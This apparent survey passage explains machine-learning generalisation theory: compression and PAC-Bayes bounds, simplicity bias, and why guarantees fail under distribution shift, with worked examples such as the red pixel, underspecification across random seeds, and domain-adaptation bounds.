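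Test error fell in proportion to m^(−0.43), where m is the number of training images, but the weights moved further from their starting values on larger samples, and the bounds grew in proportion to m^0.68. Ten times as much data would cut the error by about 63 per cent and make the bound nearly five times as large. These runs updated the weights after every image, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) considers a milder diagnosis, that a deep network's margins are distorted only around its training data, but finds no strong evidence for it.

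Nagarajan and Kolter attribute the problem to uniform convergence itself, because it has to hold for the whole class at once. They construct linear classifiers and neural networks, with more weights than examples, for which gradient descent provably generalises. They then restrict the class as far as possible, to hypotheses that gradient descent would return from some sample and whose risk is at most a small number ε. Even over this class, any uniform bound on the gap between training and test error is at least about 1 − ε.

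Every remaining hypothesis has almost no risk, so a gap that large can arise only if one of them gets nearly the whole training sample wrong. A uniform bound has to cover that hypothesis because gradient descent would return it from another sample, though not from this one. The classifiers in these examples generalise because the boundary between the classes is simple on a large scale, but the boundary also has what Nagarajan and Kolter call "microscopic complexities". The proof applies to their constructed examples and leaves open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularisation.

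### Compression bounds

A bound can avoid this problem by charging for the hypothesis the learner chose, and not for the worst one in the class. The weighted union bound does so, because it depends on the weight p(h) given to that hypothesis in advance. To use it, someone has to assign weights to all the functions a network might compute. Wilson describes a practical way, which is to fix a coding scheme before seeing the data and give more weight to networks with shorter codes. If the code for h takes C(h) bits, the bound becomes

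R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (C(h) ln 2 + 2 ln C(h) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) )

with probability at least 1 − δ. The term 2 ln C(h) pays for marking where the code ends. Anyone can evaluate the bound by training a network by any method, measuring its training error, compressing it and reading off the size of the file. The training method need not favour short codes. If it does not, the file will be large and the bound loose.

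Stored at 32 bits per weight, the small Inception network occupies 53 million bits. For CIFAR-10, with m = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the square root is then about 19, which is useless because risk cannot exceed 1. If someone could compress a network with no training errors to 1,000 bytes, the bound would guarantee a risk below 24 per cent.

No such compression is possible for a network that has fitted random labels. Anyone who had the images and the network could recover the labels, so the network's code must be about as long as the shortest description of the labels. Recording each random choice among ten classes takes 3.32 bits, or 166,000 bits in all, which gives a bound of 1.07. The formula therefore gives different bounds for the two runs, although the VC dimension is the same for both.

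PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from a single network to a probability distribution Q over networks. They replace ln(1/p(h)) with the relative entropy between Q and the distribution P fixed in advance, which is the average over Q of ln(Q/P). This term is often smaller, because when a whole region of weight settings fits the data equally well, Q can spread over the region instead of specifying the point that training reached.

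The resulting guarantees can be informative. Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues showed in 2022, with at least 95 per cent confidence, that a network with millions of weights has an error of at most 16.6 per cent on CIFAR-10. For comparison, the small Inception network's measured error was between 11 and 14 per cent, depending on the regularisation. Lotfi, Finzi and their colleagues later extended such bounds to language models with billions of weights, for which they had to handle a loss with no upper limit and tokens (the units of text a model predicts) that depend on one another. Some of these bounds become tighter as the model grows. Like the VC bound, all these guarantees cover only data from the training distribution.

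### Does the older theory already cover deep learning?

Wilson concludes that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". Countable-hypothesis bounds date from the 1980s and PAC-Bayes from the 1990s. The supposedly strange behaviour of neural networks also appears in much simpler models. Wilson's penalised polynomial, with terms up to x¹⁵⁰, fits a sensible curve to structured data but can also pass through every point of pure noise. A Gaussian process, a classical method that starts from a probability distribution over functions, reproduces the results of the experiment with partly random CIFAR-10 labels.

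Double descent is another supposed anomaly. As a network gains weights, its test error may fall, rise until the network has just enough weights to fit the training data perfectly, and then fall again. Wilson obtains the same curve from a linear model and traces the first report of it to 1989. The proposed explanation is that once many weight settings fit perfectly, additional weights mostly enlarge the regions of flat solutions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the fit. Flat solutions take fewer bits to describe, so a larger network can end up with a simpler function.

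On this account, training finds simple solutions because they fill most of the space of good solutions, and the optimisation method matters less than many researchers assumed. Wilson cites work by Chiang and colleagues, who drew weights at random until a set fit the training data. The resulting networks generalised about as well as ones trained by gradient descent.

Zhang and colleagues restated their position in 2021 and said that theorists still lacked a formal measure by which such large networks count as simple. Wilson's answer, compressed size, is a good one. But researchers measure the compressed size in the bound after training, so the bound explains why a network that fits its data and compresses well will generalise, but not why training on photographs or text should produce such a network. Wilson acknowledges that researchers do not know exactly why larger networks compress better.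 Other open problems in the paper include how networks learn useful internal representations and why paths of almost zero training loss connect solutions from separate training runs.

Researchers also dispute what the bounds apply to. Nagarajan and Kolter objected in 2019 that the tighter bounds held only for a compressed, randomised or otherwise altered version of the trained network. Wilson replies that the compressed network often performs nearly as well as the original, and that the recent bounds for billion-weight language models do not rely on such alterations. Nagarajan and Kolter also proved that PAC-Bayes bounds become nearly vacuous in their constructed examples. This does not contradict the useful values on CIFAR-10, but one has to compute the bound in each case before relying on it. As recently as July 2026, Zhao wrote that one of the field's main questions was which bounds remain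 informative for modern networks.

### The simplicity bias

Researchers call the tendency of networks to fit their data with simple functions the simplicity bias, but "simple" is hard to define. For linear models, the size of the weights seems a natural measure, because gradient descent that starts from zero ends at the solution with the smallest weights, but smaller weights do not always mean lower test error. Zhang and colleagues found that preprocessing the MNIST images halved the test error of such a model, from 1.2 to 0.6 per cent, while the size of its weights rose from about 220 to 390.

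Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, used a different measure. They followed a network's output along the straight line between two training examples, added up its rises and falls, and averaged over many pairs. Earlier research had traced the simplicity bias largely to the activation function, the curve each unit applies to its input, and to ReLUs in particular. So they replaced the ReLU with a curve learned from data to see whether a different bias would do better.

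The learned curve consisted of about 50 points joined by straight segments, so it could take almost any shape. Training had two loops. The inner loop trained a network from random weights with the curve held fixed. The outer loop adjusted the curve to reduce the error on held-out data. The process then repeated with new random weights and a new split of the data. This favoured curves that help a network generalise over curves that suit one particular set of starting weights.

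For image classification, the learned activation functions brought little improvement. When the search started from a ReLU, it produced a smoothed version that closely resembles the GeLU, which is already widely used. Designers seem to have found a near-optimal bias for these tasks by trial and error.

On other tasks, the ReLU's bias hurt performance. One test used the same images but required the network to output the class as a number, such as 7 for a picture of a seven. Learned curves clearly improved accuracy, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions. On 16 tabular datasets, ordinary networks mostly did worse than decision trees, and learned curves removed the deficit. The best level of complexity varied between datasets, so a general preference for complexity would have been no better than one for simplicity.

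The largest differences came on arithmetic with remainders, such as adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 27. ReLU networks often memorise the training examples and generalise only after much further training, a delay known as grokking. A network with a learned, wave-like curve converged about ten times faster. A single curve learned on 22 arithmetic tasks together averaged 61.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 19.9 per cent for ReLUs.

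Teney and colleagues also trained networks on collages that joined an MNIST digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph, where either half was enough to predict the label. The ReLU network used only the digit, so its accuracy fell to chance when the digit no longer matched the label. One learned curve moved the network towards the photographs and another towards the digits. However, the researchers found the curve that favoured photographs by using held-out collages in which only the photograph predicted the label. Nothing in the training collages favoured the photograph, so that information came from the held-out ones. The shift towards photographs was also incomplete, and with long enough training the network went back to relying mainly on the digit.

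All these experiments used small, fully connected networks, and it is unclear how far the results carry over to larger architectures. Still, they are evidence that a bias toward simplicity is not always good, and they show that a designer can change a network's bias without changing its number of weights.

### Measuring inductive bias in bits

If the data leave many hypotheses standing, one can ask how much more information a learner needs to pick a good one. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, define this quantity as

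I = −log₂ (share of the hypotheses fitting the training data that also generalise)

where "generalise" means having a test error below some chosen level. If 1 in 1,024 fitting hypotheses generalises, then I = −log₂(1/1,024) = 10 bits. Ten answers to well-chosen yes-or-no questions, each of which halves the candidates, would supply them.

In the example of ten photographs with seven labels known, eight labellings remain and one is entirely right, so 3 bits are missing. An eighth label reduces this to 2 bits. The number of missing bits also depends on the chosen error level. If one mistake on the three unlabelled photographs is acceptable, four of the eight labellings qualify, and only 1 bit is missing.

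Nobody can list the hypotheses for real tasks, so Boopathy and colleagues derived an approximate upper limit on the missing information. They considered all functions that do not vary too rapidly with the input, and found that the missing information grows exponentially with the number of independent directions in which the inputs vary. For ImageNet it came to about 10⁴¹ bits, more than any network's file could hold, and it remained enormous even with many orders of magnitude more training images. The figure mainly reflects the vast space of functions they considered.

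Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*, replaced the upper limit with an estimate and made the choice of hypothesis space explicit. They sampled hypotheses fitted to the training data, recorded their test errors, and fitted a curve to the distribution of those errors to estimate the probability of reaching the target. They did this for a space of smooth functions built from bell-shaped bumps (a Gaussian kernel) and a space of large neural networks trained by gradient descent. Omniglot, the third task in the table, requires a learner to recognise handwritten characters after seeing one example of each.

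| Task | Upper limit, 2023 (bits) | Estimate, kernel functions, 2024 (bits) | Estimate, neural networks, 2024 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 2,568 | 37.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.4 × 10³² | 2,670 | 327.3 |
| Omniglot | 1.8 × 10¹⁴⁵ | 2,857 | 1,925.6 |

By these estimates, simply choosing a neural network supplies about 2,500 of the bits that MNIST requires. That choice helps much less with Omniglot, which requires the assumption that new images relate to new labels in the same way as the examples do, an assumption not built into a plain network.

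The individual numbers are less reliable than the comparison. A value of 37.6 bits means about one trained network in 200 billion reaches the target error. Nobody can train that many, so the estimate relies on extrapolating the fitted curve far beyond any error the researchers observed. Every value also depends on the hypothesis space and the probabilities assigned within it, as the gap between the two columns of estimates shows.

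The definition does not require the test data to come from the training distribution. Suppose again that every cat on the website sits on a sofa and every dog stands on grass, and that 1 in 1,024 fitting hypotheses does well on new photographs from the site. Suppose also that one in eight of those hypotheses classifies by the animal's shape and the rest by the background. A learner that must recognise a dog on a sofa then needs 13 more bits of information. More photographs from the website could supply ten of these bits, but not the other three, because shape and background always indicate the same label there.

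## Where does the guarantee fail when the test distribution changes?

The reason those last three bits are out of reach lies in a single step of the proof behind the guarantee.

### The step that uses the training distribution

The guarantee fails at the step that applies Hoeffding's inequality, which with high probability bounds the gap between the empirical risk R̂(h) and the probability that h errs on a single training example. That probability equals R(h), the risk over the training distribution D, only because the examples are drawn from D. If the test distribution is a different D′, the inequality doesn't bound the gap between R̂(h) and the test risk R′(h), because that would require training examples drawn from D′.

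The later steps do not repair this, because the union bound only adds up probabilities and Sauer's lemma only counts labellings. The ghost sample in the VC proof must also come from D, because the random swaps leave the probabilities unchanged only if both samples have the same distribution. If the ghost sample came from a night camera, a swap could put a night photograph into a training sample that would never have contained one.

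The error on new data therefore splits into two parts:

R′(h) − R̂(h) = [R′(h) − R(h)] + [R(h) − R̂(h)]

The second bracket is the generalisation gap, which shrinks as the sample grows, but the first bracket does not depend on the sample size. Even with enough examples from D to make the gap negligible, R′(h) may still be anywhere between 0 and 1.

### The red pixel

Aaronson and colleagues give an example in which the first bracket is as large as possible. Every photograph in a training set of cats and dogs happens to have a red pixel in the top left corner, and in the test photographs that pixel is yellow. Nobody expects a real classifier to fail for this reason, but the classical theory cannot explain why it wouldn't.

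Let x₁ be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let x₂ be 0 for a red pixel and 1 for a yellow one. The correct label is x₁. The learner chooses between f = x₁ and h = x₁ XOR x₂, where XOR ("exclusive or") returns 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1.

| Photograph | x₁ | x₂ | f = x₁ | h = x₁ XOR x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, red pixel (training) | 0 | 0 | cat | cat |
| Dog, red pixel (training) | 1 | 0 | dog | dog |
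| Cat, yellow pixel (test) | 0 | 1 | cat | dog |
| Dog, yellow pixel (test) | 1 | 1 | dog | cat |

A class with two members is the smallest that leaves anything to learn. Its VC dimension is 1, because f and h disagree about any photograph with a yellow pixel, but two hypotheses cannot produce all four labellings of a pair. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the finite-class formula asks for

m ≥ (ln 2 + ln 200) / (2 × 0.05²) = 5.99 / 0.005 ≈ 1,200 examples.

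If the learner has them, the theorem guarantees that, with 99 per cent probability, each hypothesis has a risk over D within 0.05 of its empirical risk. This holds because both hypotheses have zero risk and zero empirical risk. Empirical risk minimisation may therefore return either one. If it returns h, h will label every test cat a dog and every test dog a cat, so R′(h) = 1.

A million photographs from the same source would not break the tie between the hypotheses that fit the data. A held-out set would not break it either, because its photographs also have red pixels and h gets all of them right. Half of the tied hypotheses do well at test, so the learner lacks exactly one bit of information, which a single labelled photograph with a yellow pixel would supply.

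The tie can also occur when D contains yellow pixels. If one photograph in 1,000 contains a yellow pixel, h has a risk of 0.001 over D, far below the tolerance of 0.05. A sample of 1,200 photographs has a probability of 0.999^1200, or about 30 per cent, of containing no yellow pixels, in which case it cannot distinguish f from h. More data from D would help in this case, reducing the chance of a tie to 1 per cent with 4,600 photographs. But a learner who wants only the stated guarantee has no reason to collect that many.

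A small hypothesis class limits how badly a sample can misrepresent the training distribution D, but not how much two hypotheses that agree on D can disagree elsewhere.

### Grue emeralds

The red pixel is a modern version of a riddle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. As Aaronson and colleagues retell it, "grue" means green until 1 January 2030 and blue thereafter. All the evidence that emeralds are green is equally evidence that they are grue, but the two hypotheses make opposite predictions for 2030. Like the pixel, the date has one value throughout training and another at test.

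Goodman argued that whether a colour concept seems contrived depends on which colour words are basic. Grue seems contrived to us because we need a date to define it. But he imagined people whose basic colour words are "grue" and "bleen", which means blue until 2030 and green thereafter. To them green is the contrived idea, because they can define it only as "grue until 2030 and bleen thereafter". The same reversal works for the photographs if the learner receives z = x₁ XOR x₂ as an input in place of x₁. Then h is z, and f becomes z XOR x₂.

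Critics raise the same objection to measuring simplicity by program length, but it is more pressing here. In the earlier arithmetic example, a learner could at least have tested f(x) = x against its cubic rival by asking for another value. No red-pixel photograph separates f from h. Aaronson and colleagues conclude that someone could fix the training distribution, the test distribution, the sample and the hypothesis class, and success would still depend on which hypotheses the algorithm favours by default. (The default they propose is to prefer hypotheses that use few input features, and they prove a guarantee for it.)

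### Identical training, different models

Goodman's riddle might not matter in practice if training always resolved ties between hypotheses that fit the data equally well in the same, sensible way. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, tested whether it does. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution.

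D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic. Each infected person infects others at a rate b per day and stays infectious for L days on average. At the start, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of b − 1/L, and early case counts determine only that difference. An infection that lasts one day with b = 1.2 and one that lasts 20 days with b = 0.25 both grow at a rate of 0.2 per day, but about 1.5 per cent of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic and about 48 per cent at the peak of the second. When they fitted the model to early data by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of L.

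Underspecification differs from a more familiar problem, in which the misleading feature really is the better predictor on D. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, gives an example with three quantities:

X₁ = noise,  Y = X₁ + noise,  X₂ = a·Y + noise,

where each noise term is independent and has variance 1. The task is to predict Y. With a = 10 in training, predicting Y by X₁ gives a mean squared error of 1, and predicting it by X₂/10 gives an error of 0.01. Any learner that minimises training error will rely on X₂. If a changes to −200 at test, the error of X₂/10 rises to 882, while that of X₁ is still 1. More training data would only confirm the bad choice, and every training run would make it.

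In an underspecified procedure, by contrast, identical runs can fail differently. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and other random choices. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million other images. They tested all copies on corrupted versions of the ImageNet test images and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

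| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, unchanged | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary images poorly predicted its accuracy on corrupted ones. Two copies disagreed on 16 per cent of the ImageNet test images and 51 per cent of the ObjectNet images.

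The table also shows that underspecification does not explain most of the fall in accuracy on ObjectNet. Accuracy dropped to about 26 per cent whichever seed the researchers used, so that part of the fall comes from some bias that all the copies share.

D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, changing only the random seed. The copies' performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set. In two copies they compared, the predicted probabilities were about equally reliable for each of the four familiar camera types, but differed in reliability for the fifth. Linear models had the same problem. The team built 1,000 of them to predict eye pressure from genetic variants, choosing at random among variants that nearly always occur together. These models did about equally well on British patients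 but varied far more on non-British ones, and the rank correlation between their scores on the two groups was only 0.135.

Later work has found the same pattern when researchers vary more than the seed. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) reports that image classifiers trained with different settings can have similar in-distribution accuracy but perform very differently on data with other classes. Geometric properties of the networks' internal representations of training-distribution images consistently predicted these differences, while in-distribution accuracy predicted them only weakly and inconsistently. Data from the training distribution may thus help predict how a particular model will behave elsewhere, even if the model's accuracy on that data does not.

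### Language models with the same loss

A language model's loss is the logarithmic loss described earlier for Solomonoff induction, averaged over the tokens it predicts. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that even the lowest possible test loss leaves important behaviour undetermined.

Researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on strings such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. Every such string obeys two rules: it has as many a's as b's, and no a follows a b. They then prompted the model with beginnings such as abaa, which already break the second rule, to test whether it would still complete them with equal numbers of a's and b's. The training distribution gives these prompts zero probability, so the loss is the same however the model completes them.

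When given rule-breaking prompts, the transformer balanced the letters in 43.7 per cent of cases, averaged over 20 seeds, while an untrained network never did. Reizinger and colleagues also trained one model with extra examples that encouraged balanced completions and another with extra examples that discouraged them. All three trained models reached the same minimal test loss but completed the rule-breaking prompts very differently. The 43.7 per cent must therefore come from the inductive bias of the transformer and its training.

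Large language models learn from such varied text that few prompts have a probability of exactly zero, but a low average loss still doesn't guarantee good answers to rare prompts. If a certain kind of prompt makes up one millionth of the training distribution, and a model's bad answers to it add 10 bits of loss each time, the average loss rises by only 0.00001 bits. Reizinger and colleagues prove a result of this kind for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They start with an idealised distribution of text for which a perfect model provably has this ability. They then construct another model whose loss is as close to the minimum as one likes, but which gives the wrong answer after a long enough prompt. The proof doesn't show that ordinary training would produce such a model, and the transformer's partial success with the balanced strings suggests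 that training has helpful defaults too.

Loss can also be a poor guide to accuracy on the new data themselves. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) evaluates copies of a model saved during training. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. On in-distribution data, perplexity and the model's score on the task had a correlation of −0.94. On out-of-distribution data, the copy with the best accuracy had one of the worst perplexities. The paper attributes this to the model's growing confidence. A wrong answer adds 3.3 bits to the total loss if the model gave the right answer a probability of 10 per cent, and 10 bits if it gave it 0.1 per cent, but either counts as one mistake in the accuracy score.

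### Accuracy on the line

A serious objection to this argument is that, in many experiments, the models that do best in-distribution also consistently do best out-of-distribution. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained and evaluated more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on D′ against its accuracy on D. Both axes used the probit scale, which converts an accuracy into a position on the bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes 1 and 97.7 per cent becomes 2.

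For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a newly collected imitation of it, out-of-distribution accuracy was almost a linear function of in-distribution accuracy (R² = 0.997). For satellite images from later years, with accuracy measured on the worst-performing region of the world, R² was 0.984. The fitted lines lay below the diagonal, so accuracy fell under the shift, but by a predictable amount. Bigger training sets, longer training and different settings moved models along the line but did not take them off it. Anyone working on such a problem could reasonably improve in-distribution accuracy and expect out-of-distribution accuracy to rise too.

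Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple model. Two classes have inputs centred on μ and −μ in a space of d dimensions, with noise of standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier measures each input along some direction θ (a vector of length 1) and takes the sign. Its accuracy on the probit scale is then θ·μ/σ. The shift moves the centre to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and multiplies the noise by γ. On the shifted data,

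probit accuracy = (αθ·μ + βθ·Δ) / (γσ) = (α/γ) × (probit accuracy on D) + βθ·Δ/(γσ).

In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one. With d = 100,000, θ·Δ is typically about 0.003, so the last term nearly vanishes and every linear classifier lies on nearly the same line. If α/γ = 0.7, for instance, accuracy falls from 84 to 76 per cent, or from 97.7 to 92 per cent.

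The derivation requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the classifier. If the shift points along a feature the classifier uses, θ·Δ can be as large as 1, and two classifiers with equal accuracy on D can have very different accuracy after the shift. The yellow pixel is a shift of this kind because h depends on that pixel, even though it is only one among thousands.

The regularity also conflicts less with the seed experiments than it seems to. Miller and colleagues compared models with a wide range of accuracies, so R² barely falls when models with the same in-distribution accuracy differ by a few points out of distribution. D'Amour and colleagues compared models with almost identical in-distribution accuracies, which removes the variation that produces the line. The regularity is therefore more useful for choosing between a poor model and a good one than for choosing among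 several good candidates.

### Where the line disappears or reverses

Miller and colleagues themselves reported exceptions. The worst was Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of tissue images whose test images come from a hospital absent from training. Among models with 95 per cent in-distribution accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, to 95 per cent. Another exception was CIFAR-10 with independent random noise added to each pixel, where R² was only 0.44. A possible reason, based on their model, is that such noise changes the correlations between pixels. When they added noise with the same correlations as the images, R² rose to 0.93.

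Pretraining on other data also had mixed effects. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or the satellite images followed the same line as networks trained from scratch. On wildlife-camera photographs, they followed a different line. Miller and colleagues conjecture that ImageNet's more varied viewpoints prepared the networks for new camera positions, whereas satellite images are always taken from directly overhead.

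Higher in-distribution accuracy can even go with lower out-of-distribution accuracy. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy labels combined with many irrelevant features can be enough to produce this negative correlation. For linear classifiers, the paper proves a lower bound on the out-of-distribution error and identifies the conditions that make the error large.

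How much such reversals matter in practice depends on how common they are, and benchmarks may give a misleading impression of this. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive the conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious features, which are features with an unstable link to the label. When those conditions hold, the line disappears. Most of the leading benchmarks they audited still show it, so they conclude that these benchmarks are unsuited to testing for spurious features. This is a good reason not to treat a high score on them as proof that a model doesn't rely on such features. The audit doesn't establish whether the shifts that occur in deployment resemble those in these benchmarks or those in the few that pass.

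Models with higher in-distribution accuracy can do better on a whole test set but worse on a large part of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which test examples each one got right. They then used an optimisation procedure to search for a subset of the test examples on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse. For chest X-rays from a hospital system absent from training, the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.86 over the whole test set, but −0.60 over a subset with about three quarters of the images.

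A newer model can be more accurate than an older one on average but less accurate on the group that contains most of the patients. Suppose a new hospital has 1,000 patients, 750 in group A and 250 in group B. The older model is right for 72 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B, or 640 patients in all. The newer model, which was more accurate at the original hospital, is right for 68 per cent of group A and 80 per cent of group B, or 710 patients in all.

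A search for a negative correlation is likely to find one by chance, so the researchers tested each subset on models they had not used in the search. The reversals persisted, even when the two sets of models had different architectures. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and subsets of the most frequently misclassified images had a correlation near zero, so the search was not just collecting hard or mislabelled examples. The largest subset with a clearly negative correlation ranged from 6 per cent of the test set for sketches of objects to about half for online comments and 75 per cent for the X-rays.

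The evidence about causes is weaker. In the X-ray subset, 68 per cent of the images had a label for a less common condition of the lung's lining, compared with 61 per cent overall, a modest difference. Attempts to describe the other subsets with language models gave inconsistent results. In their preprint, Salaudeen and colleagues call the positive correlation "often an artifact" of combining different kinds of examples. The conference version has "can be an artifact", which fits the evidence better.

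The line holds only for particular models and shifts, so a developer who wants to rely on it needs some information about D′. Unlabelled inputs may be enough for a partial check. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) measures how often pairs of networks give the same answer, and reports that where agreement on D′ follows a line when plotted against agreement on D, accuracy tends to do so too. In the red-pixel example, f and h agree on every training photograph and on no test photograph, which a developer could see without test labels. The developer could not tell from the disagreement which of them was right, and if every training run had returned h, there would be no disagreement.

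## What can be proved when the two distributions are similar?

The most obvious way to try to extend the guarantee to D′ is to assume that D′ is similar to D. Theorists have made this assumption precise in several ways, which differ in how much overlap they require between D and D′ and in whether anyone can check them without test labels.

### When no input becomes much more common

Suppose the shift is a covariate shift, so the correct label for each photograph stays the same. Suppose also that no set of photographs is more than B times as likely at test as in training. The photographs that a classifier h gets wrong are one such set, and therefore

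R′(h) ≤ B · R(h).

In the day-and-night example, night photographs rose from 10 to 90 per cent of the total, so B is 9. The classifier's risk on D was 4.8 per cent, so the upper bound on its risk on D′ is 9 × 4.8 = 43.2 per cent. Its actual risk on D′ was 27.2 per cent.

If B = 10, a designer who wants at most 5 per cent test error needs at most 0.5 per cent error on the training distribution. When the class contains a perfect hypothesis, more data is enough to reach that level. For 2²⁰ hypotheses and δ = 0.01, the learner needs about 3,700 examples instead of 370. But if even the best hypothesis in the class errs on 2 per cent of the training distribution, no amount of data from D will bring the bound below 20 per cent.

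B can be very large even when each feature's distribution changes little. If each of 100 independent features has one value that becomes 1.1 times as likely at test, an input with all 100 of these values becomes 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, times as likely. Guaranteeing at most 5 per cent error at test then requires fewer than four errors per million in training.

Aaronson and colleagues prove a version that requires the ratio to be bounded only for events with a test probability of at least ε, so it allows entirely new inputs if they are rare enough. They add that this still leaves out most of the cases people care about, in which the test distribution includes inputs that never occurred in training.

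### Reweighting the training data

Someone who knows how the frequency of each input has changed can do better than assume the worst case. Let w(x) be the probability of x under D′ divided by its probability under D. Under covariate shift, the average of w(x) times the loss over D is exactly the test risk R′(h). Importance weighting therefore replaces the empirical risk with

(1/m) Σ w(xᵢ) · (loss of h on the i-th training example).

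In the day-and-night example, each day photograph gets a weight of 0.1/0.9 = 1/9 and each night photograph a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9. The weighted risk is 0.9 × 1/9 × 2 + 0.1 × 9 × 30 = 27.2 per cent, which equals the test risk.

With plenty of data, weighting changes the learner's choice only if no hypothesis in the class is right everywhere. For instance, a learner restricted to straight lines will fit a curve best where most of the training data lies, and weighting makes it fit best where most of the test inputs lie instead.

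Weighting increases the variance of the estimate. A sample of 1,000 photographs contains only about 100 taken at night, and these determine nearly the whole estimate. Its standard error is about 4.9 percentage points, the same as 84 labelled photographs from the night camera itself would give. In general, the variance depends on the average of w² over D. If the inputs follow a normal distribution and the mean of one feature shifts by one standard deviation, that average is e, or about 2.7. If ten independent features each shift by that much, it is e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

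In *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, Cortes, Mansour and Mohri prove guarantees for bounded weights, and for unbounded weights when the average of w² is finite. Shifting the mean of a normal distribution produces unbounded weights that meet this condition, but doubling its variance while keeping the mean fixed makes the average of w² infinite.

Weighting can't help with inputs outside the training support, because the sum runs only over training examples. If a tenth of the test inputs lie outside that support, the weighted risk omits them, and the true risk may be up to 10 percentage points higher.

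### A distance that depends on the hypotheses

A density ratio compares D and D′ on every possible set of inputs, which is more than a learner with a limited class H needs. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, compare them only on sets where two hypotheses in H disagree. Their HΔH-divergence is

div(D, D′) = 2 · max over h, h′ in H of | P(h ≠ h′) − P′(h ≠ h′) |,

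where P and P′ are probabilities under D and D′. They also need some hypothesis that does well on both distributions. Let h* be the hypothesis in H with the lowest sum of training and test risk, and call that sum λ. Then, for every h in H,

R′(h) ≤ R(h) + ½ div(D, D′) + λ.

The proof applies the triangle inequality twice. If h is wrong about a test input, then either h* is wrong about it too or the two disagree:

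R′(h) ≤ R′(h*) + P′(h ≠ h*).

By the definition of the divergence, the two hypotheses disagree almost as often in training:

P′(h ≠ h*) ≤ P(h ≠ h*) + ½ div(D, D′).

And if they disagree about a training input, at least one of them is wrong about it:

P(h ≠ h*) ≤ R(h) + R(h*).

Putting the three lines together gives the bound, because R(h*) + R′(h*) = λ.

The divergence can be small even when the supports differ, unlike a density ratio. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the test inputs are spread evenly between 0.1 and 1.1, and H consists of threshold hypotheses. Any two thresholds disagree on an interval, whose probability differs by at most 0.1 between training and test. If the training risk is 2 per cent and λ is 1 per cent, the test risk is at most 2 + 10 + 1 = 13 per cent. The density-ratio bound gives no limit here, because inputs above 1 never occur in training.

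Unlabelled samples are enough to estimate the divergence if H has a finite VC dimension. One way is to train a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs. The more errors the best such classifier makes, the smaller the divergence. But estimating λ generally requires test labels. Many learning bounds contain a term that cannot be estimated, including 16 of the 24 entries listed in *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020).

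The bound is also uninformative in easy cases. The two hypotheses in the red-pixel example, x₁ and x₁ XOR x₂, agree on every training input but disagree on every test input, so half the divergence is 1. The correct hypothesis, x₁, makes no errors on either distribution, so its training error and λ are both 0. The bound on the test error of x₁ is therefore 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, although the actual test error is 0. The other hypothesis has the same three terms and a test error of 1, so no valid bound that uses only these terms could be lower.

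The newest refinement does not escape this. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, removes the training error of h from the bound. The learner looks for a hypothesis h whose disagreement with each f in H on the test inputs exceeds the training error of f by at most a small amount s. Checking this takes no test labels. Applied to h*, it gives

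R′(h) ≤ P′(h ≠ h*) + R′(h*) ≤ s + R(h*) + R′(h*) = s + λ.

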